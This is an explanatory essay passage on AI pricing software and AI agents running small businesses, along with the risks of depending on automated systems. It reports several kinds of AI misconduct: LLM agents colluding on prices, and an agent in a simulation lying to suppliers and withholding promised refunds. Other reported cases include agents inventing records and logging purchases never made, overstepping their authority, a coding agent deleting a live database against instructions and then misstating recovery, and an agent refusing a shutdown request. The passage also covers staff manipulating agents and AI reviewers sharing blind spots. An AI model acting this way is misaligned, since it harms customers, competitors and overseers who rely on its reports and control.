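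The obvious objection is that the sellers learned very slowly, taking an average of about 850,000 rounds to reach stable behavior. A shop that changed its prices once a day would need more than 2,300 years, and one that changed them every minute would need about 19 months, and costs and customers would have to stay the same throughout. A firm could train its software in a simulation first, but Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) found in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* that collusion tended to break down when the software competed against rivals it hadn't trained with.

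High prices may also come from poor learning. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, compared sellers that learned only from the prices they had actually charged with sellers that also worked out what other prices would have earned. The second kind set prices much closer to competitive levels. Customers pay the same high price whatever its cause, but the cause matters to regulators because they could ask a firm to change its learning method.

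Prices may stay high without punishment. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proved that prices can approach the monopoly level when one seller uses a standard learning method and the other chooses its best response to it. Neither seller threatens the other, so a regulator who looked only for punishments would miss such cases. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) found collusion with and without punishment in a simulated financial market. Some trading programs learned to punish rivals that traded too aggressively, while others made the same learning errors and all traded too cautiously, which also raised their profits.

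### Petrol stations in Germany

Evidence from real markets is harder to get, because firms seldom announce what software they use. German petrol stations, however, have to report every price change to the authorities. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used those reports to guess which stations had adopted pricing software after it became widely available in 2017. They looked for sudden changes in behaviour, such as a station starting to adjust its prices more often and respond faster to its neighbours.

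Stations with competitors nearby raised their margins by an average of 9 per cent after adopting the software, according to the 2020 version of the paper, while stations without nearby competitors didn't raise theirs. In places with exactly two stations, margins rose by 28 per cent if both adopted the software and stayed the same if only one did. The increase began about a year after both had adopted, which is roughly what one would expect if the systems needed time to learn.

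The comparison with isolated stations is the study's most persuasive evidence. If the software had raised margins just by predicting demand better, it should have raised them at those stations too. Still, the researchers inferred who had adopted the software and couldn't see how it worked. Owners also chose when to adopt it, perhaps because they expected margins to change, though the study tried to correct for this by using decisions made at the brands' headquarters. Two stations that simply matched each other's prices very quickly might produce much the same figures, since a price cut attracts few customers if the station across the road copies it within minutes.

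### Language models as sellers

Language models largely remove the objection about speed, because their training data already includes a great deal about pricing. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put agents based on GPT-4 into a market like the one Calvano and colleagues used. The agents were given past prices and profits and could leave notes for themselves. They reached prices well above the competitive level within 300 rounds, though their instructions were to pursue long-run profit and didn't mention cooperating.

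Small changes in the wording of the instructions had a large effect on prices. When the instructions pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, the agents set lower prices, though still above the competitive level. The agents' notes suggested that they were avoiding price wars. A manager writing either set of instructions would probably have thought them harmless and would have had no reason to expect the two sets to produce different prices.

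Unlike these agents, those in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the AI testing company Andon Labs, can email and trade with one another. Several agents run competing vending machines in the same place, and each is scored on its own money. *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a game in which Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, proposed common prices to its three competitors. They agreed on $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. When the others raised their prices, the model noted that its coordination had worked.

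Andon Labs had told the agents to do whatever it took to maximise their bank balance, a stronger push than a sensible company would give. The model also sometimes showed signs of detecting that it was in a simulation, where price-fixing harms nobody. The result is therefore better evidence of what such an agent can do than of how often it would do it in a real shop. An agreement made by email is easy to prove if someone reads the agents' emails, whereas the agents in the experiment by Fish and colleagues left only their prices and some notes about avoiding price wars.

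### RealPage and shared software

In the best-known legal case, the US Department of Justice and several states sued RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords, in August 2024. They alleged that it weakened competition more directly, by collecting private information about rents and leases from competing landlords and using it to advise all of them. The complaint also described features that made the software's recommendations hard to refuse. Landlords could have the software accept them automatically, and their staff had to give reasons for rejecting one, much as Amazon's vendor managers had to justify changing an order.

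RealPage denied wrongdoing and argued that landlords were free to ignore its advice, which was sometimes to lower the rent. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim found some support for both sides. Buildings that used pricing software raised rents faster in good times and cut them faster in bad times, as one would expect if the software gave landlords better information. But the pattern of rents was more consistent with coordination among the software's users than with independent decisions.

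In November 2025 the department proposed a settlement in which RealPage would admit no wrongdoing. The company would stop using competitors' private data to calculate a landlord's rents, and any private data it used to train its models would have to be at least 12 months old. It would also have to change features that discouraged rent cuts and accept a court-appointed monitor. The month before, more than two dozen landlords and property managers had agreed to pay a total of over $141 million in a separate case brought by tenants.

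These terms deal with the sharing of private data, so they would not affect two sellers whose systems learn only from public prices. A US appeals court made a similar distinction in August 2025 in *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a case about Las Vegas hotels. It held that competitors don't break the law merely by each licensing the same pricing software. The claim before the court no longer rested on the software pooling the hotels' confidential information. US price-fixing law requires an agreement, and the sellers in the simulation by Calvano and colleagues never made one.

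## What AI agents did when given whole businesses to run

Pricing software only sets prices, while people still decide what to sell, where to buy it and whom to employ. Since 2025 Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench Arena, has given AI agents all these decisions in a few very small businesses. It ran the first with Anthropic, in Anthropic's offices.

Both companies have a commercial interest in the results. Anthropic sells the Claude models that ran several of the businesses, and Andon Labs wants to build organisations "without humans in the loop", according to its Y Combinator recruitment page, *Andon Labs*. In September 2026 it launched Pion, an agent meant to run any company, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, saw no clear purpose for the company's San Francisco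 shop except marketing. Even so, the two companies have published many of the embarrassing details themselves, and those are easier to believe than their claims of success.

### A month in charge of a fridge

Anthropic's June 2025 report *Project Vend* describes the first trial. For about a month, an agent nicknamed Claudius, based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claudius was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, email wholesalers, change prices at the checkout and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It could also keep notes, which it needed because the shop's full history wouldn't fit in its context window, the limited amount of text a language model can take in at once.

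Andon Labs' employees restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. They also posed as the wholesalers without telling Claudius, so its emails never reached a real company.

Claudius was good at finding products. When someone asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers. It also set up a pre-order service after an employee suggested one. It was much worse at making money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which costs $15 online, and Claudius replied that it would bear the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. The largest loss came from tungsten cubes. One employee asked for a cube as a joke, others joined in, and Claudius quoted prices without checking the cost. It then bought a large batch and sold the cubes for less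 than it had paid.

Employees also talked Claudius into discounts, including 25 per cent off for anyone who worked at Anthropic. Nearly all of the customers worked there, and with that discount a shop has to price its goods a third above cost to break even. When an employee questioned the policy, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Claudius could accept a correction and then carry on as before, which made it harder to supervise than conventional ordering software, where correcting a cost changes every later order.

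Anthropic concluded that it wouldn't hire Claudius, but thought that better instructions and tools could fix most of the mistakes.

### Checklists and an AI chief executive

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) appeared that December. Claudius had moved to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Anthropic had given it a system for tracking customers and orders, a view of what each item had cost, a web browser, and a way to collect payment before ordering. Anthropic did not let it pay suppliers, so a person had to approve every purchase. The business expanded to New York and London, and it mostly stopped having weeks in which it lost money.

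Anthropic counts required procedures among the changes that helped most. Claudius now had to look up the price and delivery time before quoting for a new product. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates got longer, but both were realistic. The rule worked roughly like a checklist for a new employee, and it didn't require making the model a better trader.

Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, to act as Claudius's chief executive. Cash set sales targets and ruled on requests for lenient treatment of customers. Discounts then fell by about 80 per cent, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But while Cash refused more than 100 requests for leniency, it approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits.

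Refunds can cost far more than the discounts they replace. On a $10 item, a 20 per cent discount reduces the shop's income by $2, while a full refund reduces it by $10. A manager who watched only the discount figure would have thought Cash, the new chief executive, was a great success, but Anthropic suspects that the shop made money in spite of Cash.

Its explanation is that Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. Shared blind spots weaken any review process. Suppose a shopkeeper proposes ten bad deals. A reviewer who independently spots 80 per cent of them lets two through. A reviewer that finds the same deals attractive for the same reasons could let through nearly all ten, and each one would still be logged as approved. The two agents also spent some nights exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence," until Anthropic wrote firmer instructions.

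Another agent, which designed and ordered T-shirts and other merchandise, was more useful. Anthropic thinks this was partly because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's.

It's hard to say how much each change contributed, because Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions over the same period. By then, many employees had also grown tired of pestering the shop for discounts.

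### A shop in San Francisco

In 2026 Andon Labs moved from office fridges to a shop in San Francisco, which it leased for three years at $7,500 a month. It gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and instructions to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural. It held about 20 job interviews by video call with its camera off, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). The shop, Andon Market, opened on 1 April, but Luna had failed to schedule any staff for that day (SFist, 2026).

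Luna had limited authority over its workers. Stan (2026) explains in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay. A monitoring system compares Luna's actions with its instructions and alerts Andon Labs' staff if the two conflict.

Early on, Luna had spent about $15,000 on stock and taken $2,000 in sales, its founders told Good Morning America. Luna estimated that the shop needed about $500 a day to cover its monthly expenses, according to Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*. After five months the shop's balance had fallen to $61,186, according to Time, as cited in NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*. It is unclear from the reports whether rent, which is $37,500 for five months, comes out of that balance. If Andon Labs pays it separately,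 the shop has done much worse than the balance suggests.

An SFGate reporter, quoted on Slashdot, visited the shop on a sunny September afternoon and found no other customers. The reporter said the shop's revenue was far below what Andon Labs paid to run the model.

In August Andon Labs announced that Luna had become perhaps the first AI boss to fire a human employee. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, and for months it only issued warnings and arranged training. Eventually Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own policies and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out. The company acknowledged that Luna had "needed a nudge," according to Pirate Wires (2026).

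*On Running a Real Business*, a post published in Luna's name, had presented Luna as the one in charge. If the shop failed, according to the post, the failure would be Luna's and not that of engineers "pulling levers behind a curtain." The engineers may have intervened rarely, but one of their interventions led to the dismissal.

The clerks had more control than their position suggested. One told IEEE Spectrum, "It's almost like I'm running the store," and described the AI as holding a checklist. He sometimes ignored Luna's requests to check the back room because he didn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. Luna also kept asking him to remove an electrical cover that it had mistaken for a loose coaster. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Luna had been given much of the formal authority over the shop floor, but the person who could see the floor kept some of the real authority.

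### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026, with an agent called Mona in charge and human baristas making the coffee. Mona started out on Google's Gemini model with a budget of just over $21,000. AP's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish* (2026) reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet contracts, obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, advertised for staff, and opened accounts with wholesalers.

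Routine ordering, which conventional software has handled for decades, gave Mona more trouble. It ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. To deal with fresh tomatoes spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for sandwiches. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes these details from Andon Labs' own post. The baristas displayed the strangest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf, including 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves. On some days Mona bought too much bread, and on others it missed the bakery's deadline and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

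Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the context window. Once old orders drop out of it, she said, Mona "completely forgets what she has ordered in the past" (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). Sterman's Beer Game players made much the same mistake, which ordinary ordering software avoids. Mona had no list of past orders that it reliably used, which is a little surprising for a model that could get a permit from the Swedish police.

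By early May the café had taken more than $5,700 and had less than $5,000 of its budget left, though much of the spending was on one-off setup costs. *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*, an AFP report in Nova News, said the café was then attracting 50 to 80 curious customers a day. Interest had faded by November, when *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) found that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

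Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, offers a possible reason. According to the report, Mona, by then running on an OpenAI model, had stopped buying pastries and other fresh food in the summer because some went to waste, and customers now left when they found nothing to eat. The report gets the café's opening date wrong, so it deserves some caution. If it's right, Mona's decision had the same flaw as the lasagne forecast that shrinks whenever the shelf is empty, because the accounts show wasted food but not the sales lost when customers walk out.

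Neither business was compared with a human-run one that had the same premises and money, and many new cafés and gift shops lose money in their first months. The losses alone therefore don't show that a person would have done better, though the mistake with the eggs is harder to excuse.

### What the simulation measures

Agents do much better in Vending-Bench, the simulation that led Andon Labs and Anthropic to try a real shop. In its second version, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It has to find suppliers, negotiate, set prices and deal with complaints, and its score is the money it has at the end. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average, compared with about $5,500 for the previous best model.

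The simulation measures whether an agent can keep pursuing a goal through thousands of small steps, which early models often couldn't do. It has no landlord, employees or permits, and no colleagues asking for tungsten. It also lacks many of the pressures that make a business behave decently. AP reports that the agent in the simulation promised customers refunds but never paid them, and lied to suppliers about competitors' prices. Withholding a refund raises the agent's score, but a real shop that did this would risk losing the customer or ending up in court. Some of the recent improvement may therefore reflect harder bargaining that no sensible owner would want, like the price-fixing in the Arena version.

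Axel Backlund, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Good Morning America that Luna could do each of the shop's basic tasks but perhaps lacked something more strategic. Vending-Bench requires relatively little strategy, because the agent never has to decide what sort of business to open.

### Being talked into bad deals

Of the failures in these businesses, this one has shrunk the most, at least with ordinary customers. By the end of 2025, Claudius was reliably setting profitable prices, but it did less well against people trying to cheat it. Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test both the old and the new set-ups in their newsroom, and they manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock. It also gave away a PlayStation and ordered a live fish. Anthropic thinks the underlying cause is that it trains its models to be helpful, so they bargain like a friend who wants to be nice.

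*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a trial at Fortune magazine in which a later agent held out better. About 25 editors and reporters asked Vendo, an Andon Labs agent, to buy supplies for a conference, and immediately tried to break it. Vendo refused to buy firearms or marijuana. One editor used Claude to forge a letter on hotel notepaper that named senior Fortune staff and contained instructions to treat a request as officially approved, but Vendo rejected that too. The trial was short and the letter may not have been very convincing, so the result is encouraging but doesn't measure how reliably the agent resists manipulation.

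### False records and overload

Inaccurate records have been more persistent. In the first month of Project Vend, Claudius told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It also reported a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" at Andon Labs, who didn't exist. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It later explained its behavior as an April Fool's joke, citing a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never happened. Anthropic doesn't know what set off the episode.

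Vendo did nothing as strange, but about a year later it still recorded goods as bought when it hadn't bought them. This error is more serious for a supervisor, who usually relies on the agent's own records and won't follow up on an item marked as bought. Vendo ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time. A business without a fixed deadline might not have noticed the problem until a shelf was empty.

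Vendo made the false entries while it was handling dozens of requests at once. Lukas Petersson, Andon Labs' chief executive, said it was very good with a single task but got "a bit overwhelmed" by a hundred in parallel. Mona's forgotten orders and Luna's forgotten policy look like a similar weakness over months instead of hours, since both agents had lost the information by the time they needed it.

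Newer models haven't solved this problem. Luna began on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and was running on Claude Opus 4.8 when it recommended the dismissal. In July, running on the newer Claude Fable 5, it recorded "no issue" for an employee who had opened the shop 91 minutes late, according to News Anyway. That may be excessive kindness more than forgetfulness. But in Project Vend, order tracking, reminders and compulsory checks seem to have helped a lot, which suggests that this kind of failure depends on the software around the model as well as the model itself.

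### Missing legal and social context

During the second phase of Project Vend, an engineer asked Claudius to agree now on a January price for a large quantity of onions. Seymour Cash welcomed the idea and drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. If the market price rose to $0.80, the shop would pay the engineer the $60 difference, and if it fell, he would pay the shop. Cash cancelled the plan after another employee pointed out that the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 American law, bans this kind of contract.

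The model may well have been able to describe the Act if asked, but it did not recognize that a friendly request for onions raised a legal question. Claudius also missed a legal problem when someone reported shoplifting from the fridge. It tried to hire that person as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

Mona's staff had similar complaints. One barista told AFP that the pay was good, but that Mona forgot his holiday requests, regularly asked him to pay for purchases himself and messaged him at all hours, although contacting staff outside working hours is frowned upon in Sweden. Success, a business magazine, reported that Luna had set women's pay $2 an hour below a man's. No other account confirms this. With so few employees, the difference could have had an innocent explanation, but an employer would need to be able to explain it.

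Mona also burdened people who had never agreed to take part. It applied to the police for outdoor seating with a sketch of a street it had never seen, and they sent it back. After ordering mistakes, it often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY." Willison considers this unethical and argues that a person should approve any message that affects outsiders.

Some evidence points the other way. Mona eventually got its permits, and Lukas Petersson says the café passed an inspection by the Swedish labour authorities, though this is his own account. Agents seem to handle rules well when the rules appear on a form they have to fill in. It's less clear whether newer models have become better at noticing rules that nobody mentions.

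### Acting beyond granted authority

Another employee had to tell Claudius that it had no authority to hire a security officer. Claudius also exceeded its powers in a vote on the chief executive's name. A member of staff convinced it, without evidence, that his whole department had voted for "Big Dawg," then proposed changing this to "Big Mihir," after a colleague. Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive, and the people running the experiment had to restore Seymour Cash to the role.

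Neither episode did any harm, because Claudius could only send messages and people could take back what it had promised. An agent with access to a company's live systems can do damage before anyone responds. In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, a programming-tools company. He had told the agent not to make further changes without his permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then wrongly told him that the data couldn't be restored, but he recovered it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable, and the company began separating test databases from live ones.

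When one of the Fortune journalists asked Vendo to shut itself down and hand control to a person, it refused. The refusal is less alarming than it sounds, because the journalist was in effect a customer, and a shop that closed whenever a customer asked would be easy to sabotage. Refusing an order from Andon Labs would matter much more, but Lichtenberg doesn't report a test of that.

Better models have not eliminated this kind of failure. During 2026, leading AI laboratories disclosed several incidents in which their own agents had acted without authorisation. More reliable agents also tend to receive more work and wider access. For example, an agent that oversteps once in every 1,000 actions and takes 100 actions a day will overstep about once every ten days. If its successor is half as likely to overstep on each action but takes 1,000 actions a day, it will overstep about every other day.

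## Dependence on systems that can stop or be withdrawn

A business that no longer trusts its ordering agent can switch it off, but then someone has to place the orders. The business needs a fallback, which is a way to keep operating when the system is unavailable or untrusted. Most firms have one when they first automate, because the people who used to do the work are still employed there. The fallback tends to disappear over the following years without anyone deciding to give it up.

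### How the way back closes

Suppose the distributor whose software places 2,000 orders a day used to have 40 buyers placing 50 each. In the first year after the handover, most of them could take over again if the software failed. Later, all but two leave or move to other jobs, and the firm keeps those two to monitor the software. If it stops then, they can place only 100 orders a day, or 5% of the usual number, even if neither has lost any skill. Nobody has updated the printed supplier list or the paper order forms either, because the current versions are in the software.

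Firms also hold less stock when software does the ordering. Suppose a warehouse sells 100 packets of pasta a day, with a standard deviation of 20, and deliveries take two days. A buyer who orders once a week needs enough safety stock for the nine days between one order and the arrival of the next. To avoid running out in 95 per cent of those periods, she needs 1.65 × 20 × √9, or 99 packets. She also holds half a week's order on average, which brings the total to 449 packets, or about four and a half days of sales. If software orders every day, the safety stock has to cover only three days, so it falls to 57 packets and the total to 107. This frees about three-quarters of the money tied up in pasta, but the average stock now lasts only about one day if ordering stops.

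The firm often does not control the last step, in which its suppliers close their telephone order desks and take orders only through a portal, as Amazon did with its lightning deals. Even if the distributor then rehired all 40 buyers, they could not order by hand, because nobody would answer the phone. Its managers would still have the right to switch off the software, but doing so would stop most of the business.

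Outages are the best available evidence of how much a business can still do by hand. Most of the large ones came from cyberattacks or ordinary software failures, and none of those described below began with a bad decision by an AI system. A firm that had to switch off a system it didn't trust would face a similar situation, but it could choose when to do so and would probably keep its data.

### Southwest Airlines, December 2022

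A winter storm just before Christmas 2022 forced nearly every US airline to cancel flights. The other airlines recovered, but Southwest cancelled more than 16,700 flights over 11 days, affecting more than 2 million passengers, according to Thrifty Traveler.

A plane can't leave without a crew that is in the right city and has had its legally required rest, so each cancellation disrupts the crew's later flights. Southwest used software to reassign crews, but the storm caused more changes than the software could handle. Watterson (2023), the airline's chief operating officer, apologised for the disruption in his Senate testimony, *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*. *Southwest explains its meltdown to Congress* quotes him as saying that the changes "overwhelmed our Crew Scheduling processes and technology."

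Fortune (2022) reported that hundreds of flights were still waiting for crews on Christmas Day, even though the weather was improving. Schedulers worked extra shifts to match crews to planes by hand, but Watterson said that adding people would not be enough to solve the problem. He told staff that the schedulers had come close to a complete plan several times, but another disruption had undone it each time.

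Suppose 50 schedulers can each reassign six crews an hour, for a total of 300. If new cancellations displace 350 crews an hour, the backlog grows by 50 an hour, and some of the finished plans are already out of date. Southwest recovered by making the problem smaller, flying only about a third of its schedule for several days while it moved crews and planes back into position. The disruption cost about $800 million and contributed to a quarterly loss of $220 million, according to FlightGlobal.

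### UNFI, June 2025

United Natural Foods supplies groceries to shops across the United States, including Whole Foods. After attackers broke into its systems on 5 June 2025, the company began processing orders by hand, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Most of its systems took about ten days to recover even partially, and shops tracked deliveries with pen and paper, according to The Record.

UNFI estimated its lost sales at $350 million to $400 million and its pre-tax costs at $65 million to $75 million, according to Distribution Strategy Group's *UNFI Restores Operations After Cyberattack, Cuts Profit Outlook for Fiscal 2025* (2025). About $20 million of the costs came from extra labour, spoilage and inefficient manual workarounds. The company had sold just over $8 billion of goods in the previous quarter, or about $88 million a day, so it lost between four and five days' sales. Since the disruption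 lasted at least twice as long, manual work and partly restored systems must have kept much of the food moving, though slowly and with a lot of overtime. Progressive Grocer's *UNFI Revises Fiscal 2025 Outlook Following Cyberattack* reports that deliveries were close to their earlier level by July, though this varied between distribution centres.

### Jaguar Land Rover, September 2025

Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) had much less to fall back on. It first responded to a cyberattack by shutting down all its global systems, and it began restarting production in stages only on 8 October, according to JLR (2025). Its highly automated production lines stood idle meanwhile, Autocar Professional reported. The company told factory staff to stay at home for several weeks, and British dealers couldn't register new cars or supply parts, according to teiss' *Cyberattack Drains £196m From JLR’s Quarterly Results*.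 A car plant needs thousands of parts to arrive in the right order, and JLR had no manual way to arrange that, whereas a warehouse worker can load a lorry from a handwritten list.

The attack cost JLR £196 million in that quarter. Revenue fell by 24 per cent, partly because the company was already phasing out its older Jaguar models. In the next quarter, the attack cost another £64 million and revenue fell by 39 per cent, according to The Independent's *Jaguar Land Rover losses deepen after crippling cyber attack* (2026). Dhar (2026), in *Fresh trouble for JLR*, puts the lost production at about 50,000 vehicles.

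JLR also had to fast-track financial support for its suppliers, who had lost their customer overnight. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that assesses major cyberattacks, estimated that the incident cost the UK £1.9 billion and affected around 5,000 businesses, Newswav reported.

A company deciding how much to spend on a fallback has little reason to count other firms' losses, such as those of JLR's suppliers. If an attack that costs UNFI $75 million comes once in ten years, a fallback that prevented the whole loss would be worth $7.5 million a year to UNFI. Counting the losses of shops left with empty shelves would raise that value, but those shops don't set UNFI's budget. Letting the fallback lapse can therefore make sense for the firm even when it is bad for the people who depend on the firm.

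### One fault in many firms

A shop can cope when one wholesaler stops delivering if another still delivers. Suppose each of 20 wholesalers loses its ordering software on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the shop can nearly always buy elsewhere. If all 20 rent the same software and it fails for all of them at once, each wholesaler still loses it on only one day in 1,000, but the shop has nobody to buy from about once every three years.

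CrowdStrike, an American security company, caused a failure of this kind on 19 July 2024 with a faulty update to software that protects Windows computers. Its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the update used 21 input fields, but the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing field, it read memory it shouldn't have and the computer crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had already crashed. Many couldn't start up to receive the correction, so technicians had to restart them in a special mode and delete the faulty file by hand.

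Those machines were less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. As at Southwest, one of its crew-tracking tools couldn't process all the changes, so the disruption continued long after CrowdStrike had fixed the original fault.

Firms that buy AI models from different companies don't share a supplier, but their models may still make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models picking at random among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer made more similar mistakes, and so did larger and more accurate models, even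 when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

These results come from tests and may not carry over to tasks such as ordering canned tomatoes. Some of the shared "errors" may also come from mistakes in the answer key, since good models would all give the correct answer and be marked wrong. Still, the results give reason to doubt that a second model is an independent check. It may keep a firm running through an outage at the first model's supplier but approve the same bad order, much as Seymour Cash shared Claudius's blind spots.

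### Why small faults can stop a whole network

In *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*, Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2022) studied how failures spread when products need several essential inputs. In their model, each firm needs m inputs and has n possible suppliers for each. A link to a supplier works with probability x, and the supplier must also be able to produce. If r is the share of firms that can produce, one supplier delivers with probability xr, all n fail with probability (1 − xr)ⁿ, and the firm needs at least one supplier to deliver each of its m inputs. So

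r = (1 − (1 − xr)ⁿ)ᵐ.

The table gives the solution for two inputs with two possible suppliers each. The last column is for a chain of only five stages, starting from suppliers that can always produce.

| Chance that a link works | Firms able to produce, very deep network | Firms able to produce, five stages |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 99% |
| 90% | 97% | 97% |
| 85% | 86% | 90% |
| 84% | 0% | 87% |

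In the deep network, a drop of one percentage point in reliability cuts output from 86 per cent to zero. Firms without supplies can't supply others, and when reliability is below about 84 per cent, these failures spread until nothing is produced. In the five-stage chain, the same drop lowers output by only three points. Real networks lie somewhere in between. Their depth is limited, but a product such as a car needs far more than two inputs, and needing more inputs makes the fall steeper.

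Elliott and colleagues also study how much firms would choose to spend on keeping links reliable. A firm pays the whole cost of a stronger link but shares the benefit with its customers and their customers. Their paper shows that firms can therefore end up at a point where a small shock to every link at once would sharply cut output. A fault in software that many firms share is a shock of this kind.

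### When the supplier withdraws the model

A company that rents an AI model can lose access to it even when the model works. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, a US export-control order barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, though Anthropic considered the bypass minor. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), and access returned the next day.

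The damage seems to have been small. Forrester's *Total Recall* points out that most large companies hadn't had time to build anything important on a three-day-old model. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and some customers moved to them. Cosmic, a web-content platform, rerouted agents and workflows to the older Claude Opus 4.8. According to Cosmic's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* (2026), those workflows stayed on Opus 4.8 after 1 July unless their owners switched them back. An owner who missed the news could therefore have had a different model making decisions for months.

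Fable 5 had also changed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the reported bypass more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests instead.

Customers of Cursor, a popular coding tool, had more warning. SpaceX bought Cursor's parent company in August 2026. On 28 August OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November, because it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that its contract allowed it to cancel after a change of ownership, and that the 76 days' notice was the longest the contract provided.

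The cut-off never happened. On the day it was due, OpenAI extended access without setting a new date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December, OpenAI announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had by then renamed the tool Grok Build, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

Cursor was also well placed to survive a cut-off. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models handled about 5 per cent of its users' traffic. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports that developers could have connected their own OpenAI accounts or gone through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud, but gives no figure for how many prepared to. A company that had built all its systems on OpenAI's models would have had the same 76 days to rebuild them.

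Routine retirements receive less attention but eventually affect every customer. In June 2026 OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would shut down GPT-5 mini and several related models on 11 December, along with any versions that customers had trained further. For customers who move from GPT-5 mini to the recommended replacement, the price of input will quadruple and the price of output will rise by 150 per cent, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026).

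Long and colleagues used GPT-5 mini and other models to run the Beer Game, and found that rewording the instructions could help one model and hurt another. A company that had spent months adjusting its instructions for GPT-5 mini would therefore have to test them again on the replacement model.

Google planned to redirect requests for two Gemini models to newer ones automatically from 1 December 2026, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). This avoids an outage, but a manager who missed the announcement might not realise that a different model was now placing her orders. A firm that runs an openly available model on its own computers avoids both this kind of outage and an unnoticed change of model, but it has to maintain the computers.

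### The case that automation makes firms harder to stop

Better software might have prevented much of Southwest's trouble. Other airlines used the same crew-scheduling tool during the storm and recovered faster, so the tool alone doesn't explain the collapse. But people working by hand couldn't rebuild the schedule quickly enough, and Southwest later tested a software update. A manual fallback may never have been possible for a problem that large, in which case better software was the only realistic alternative.

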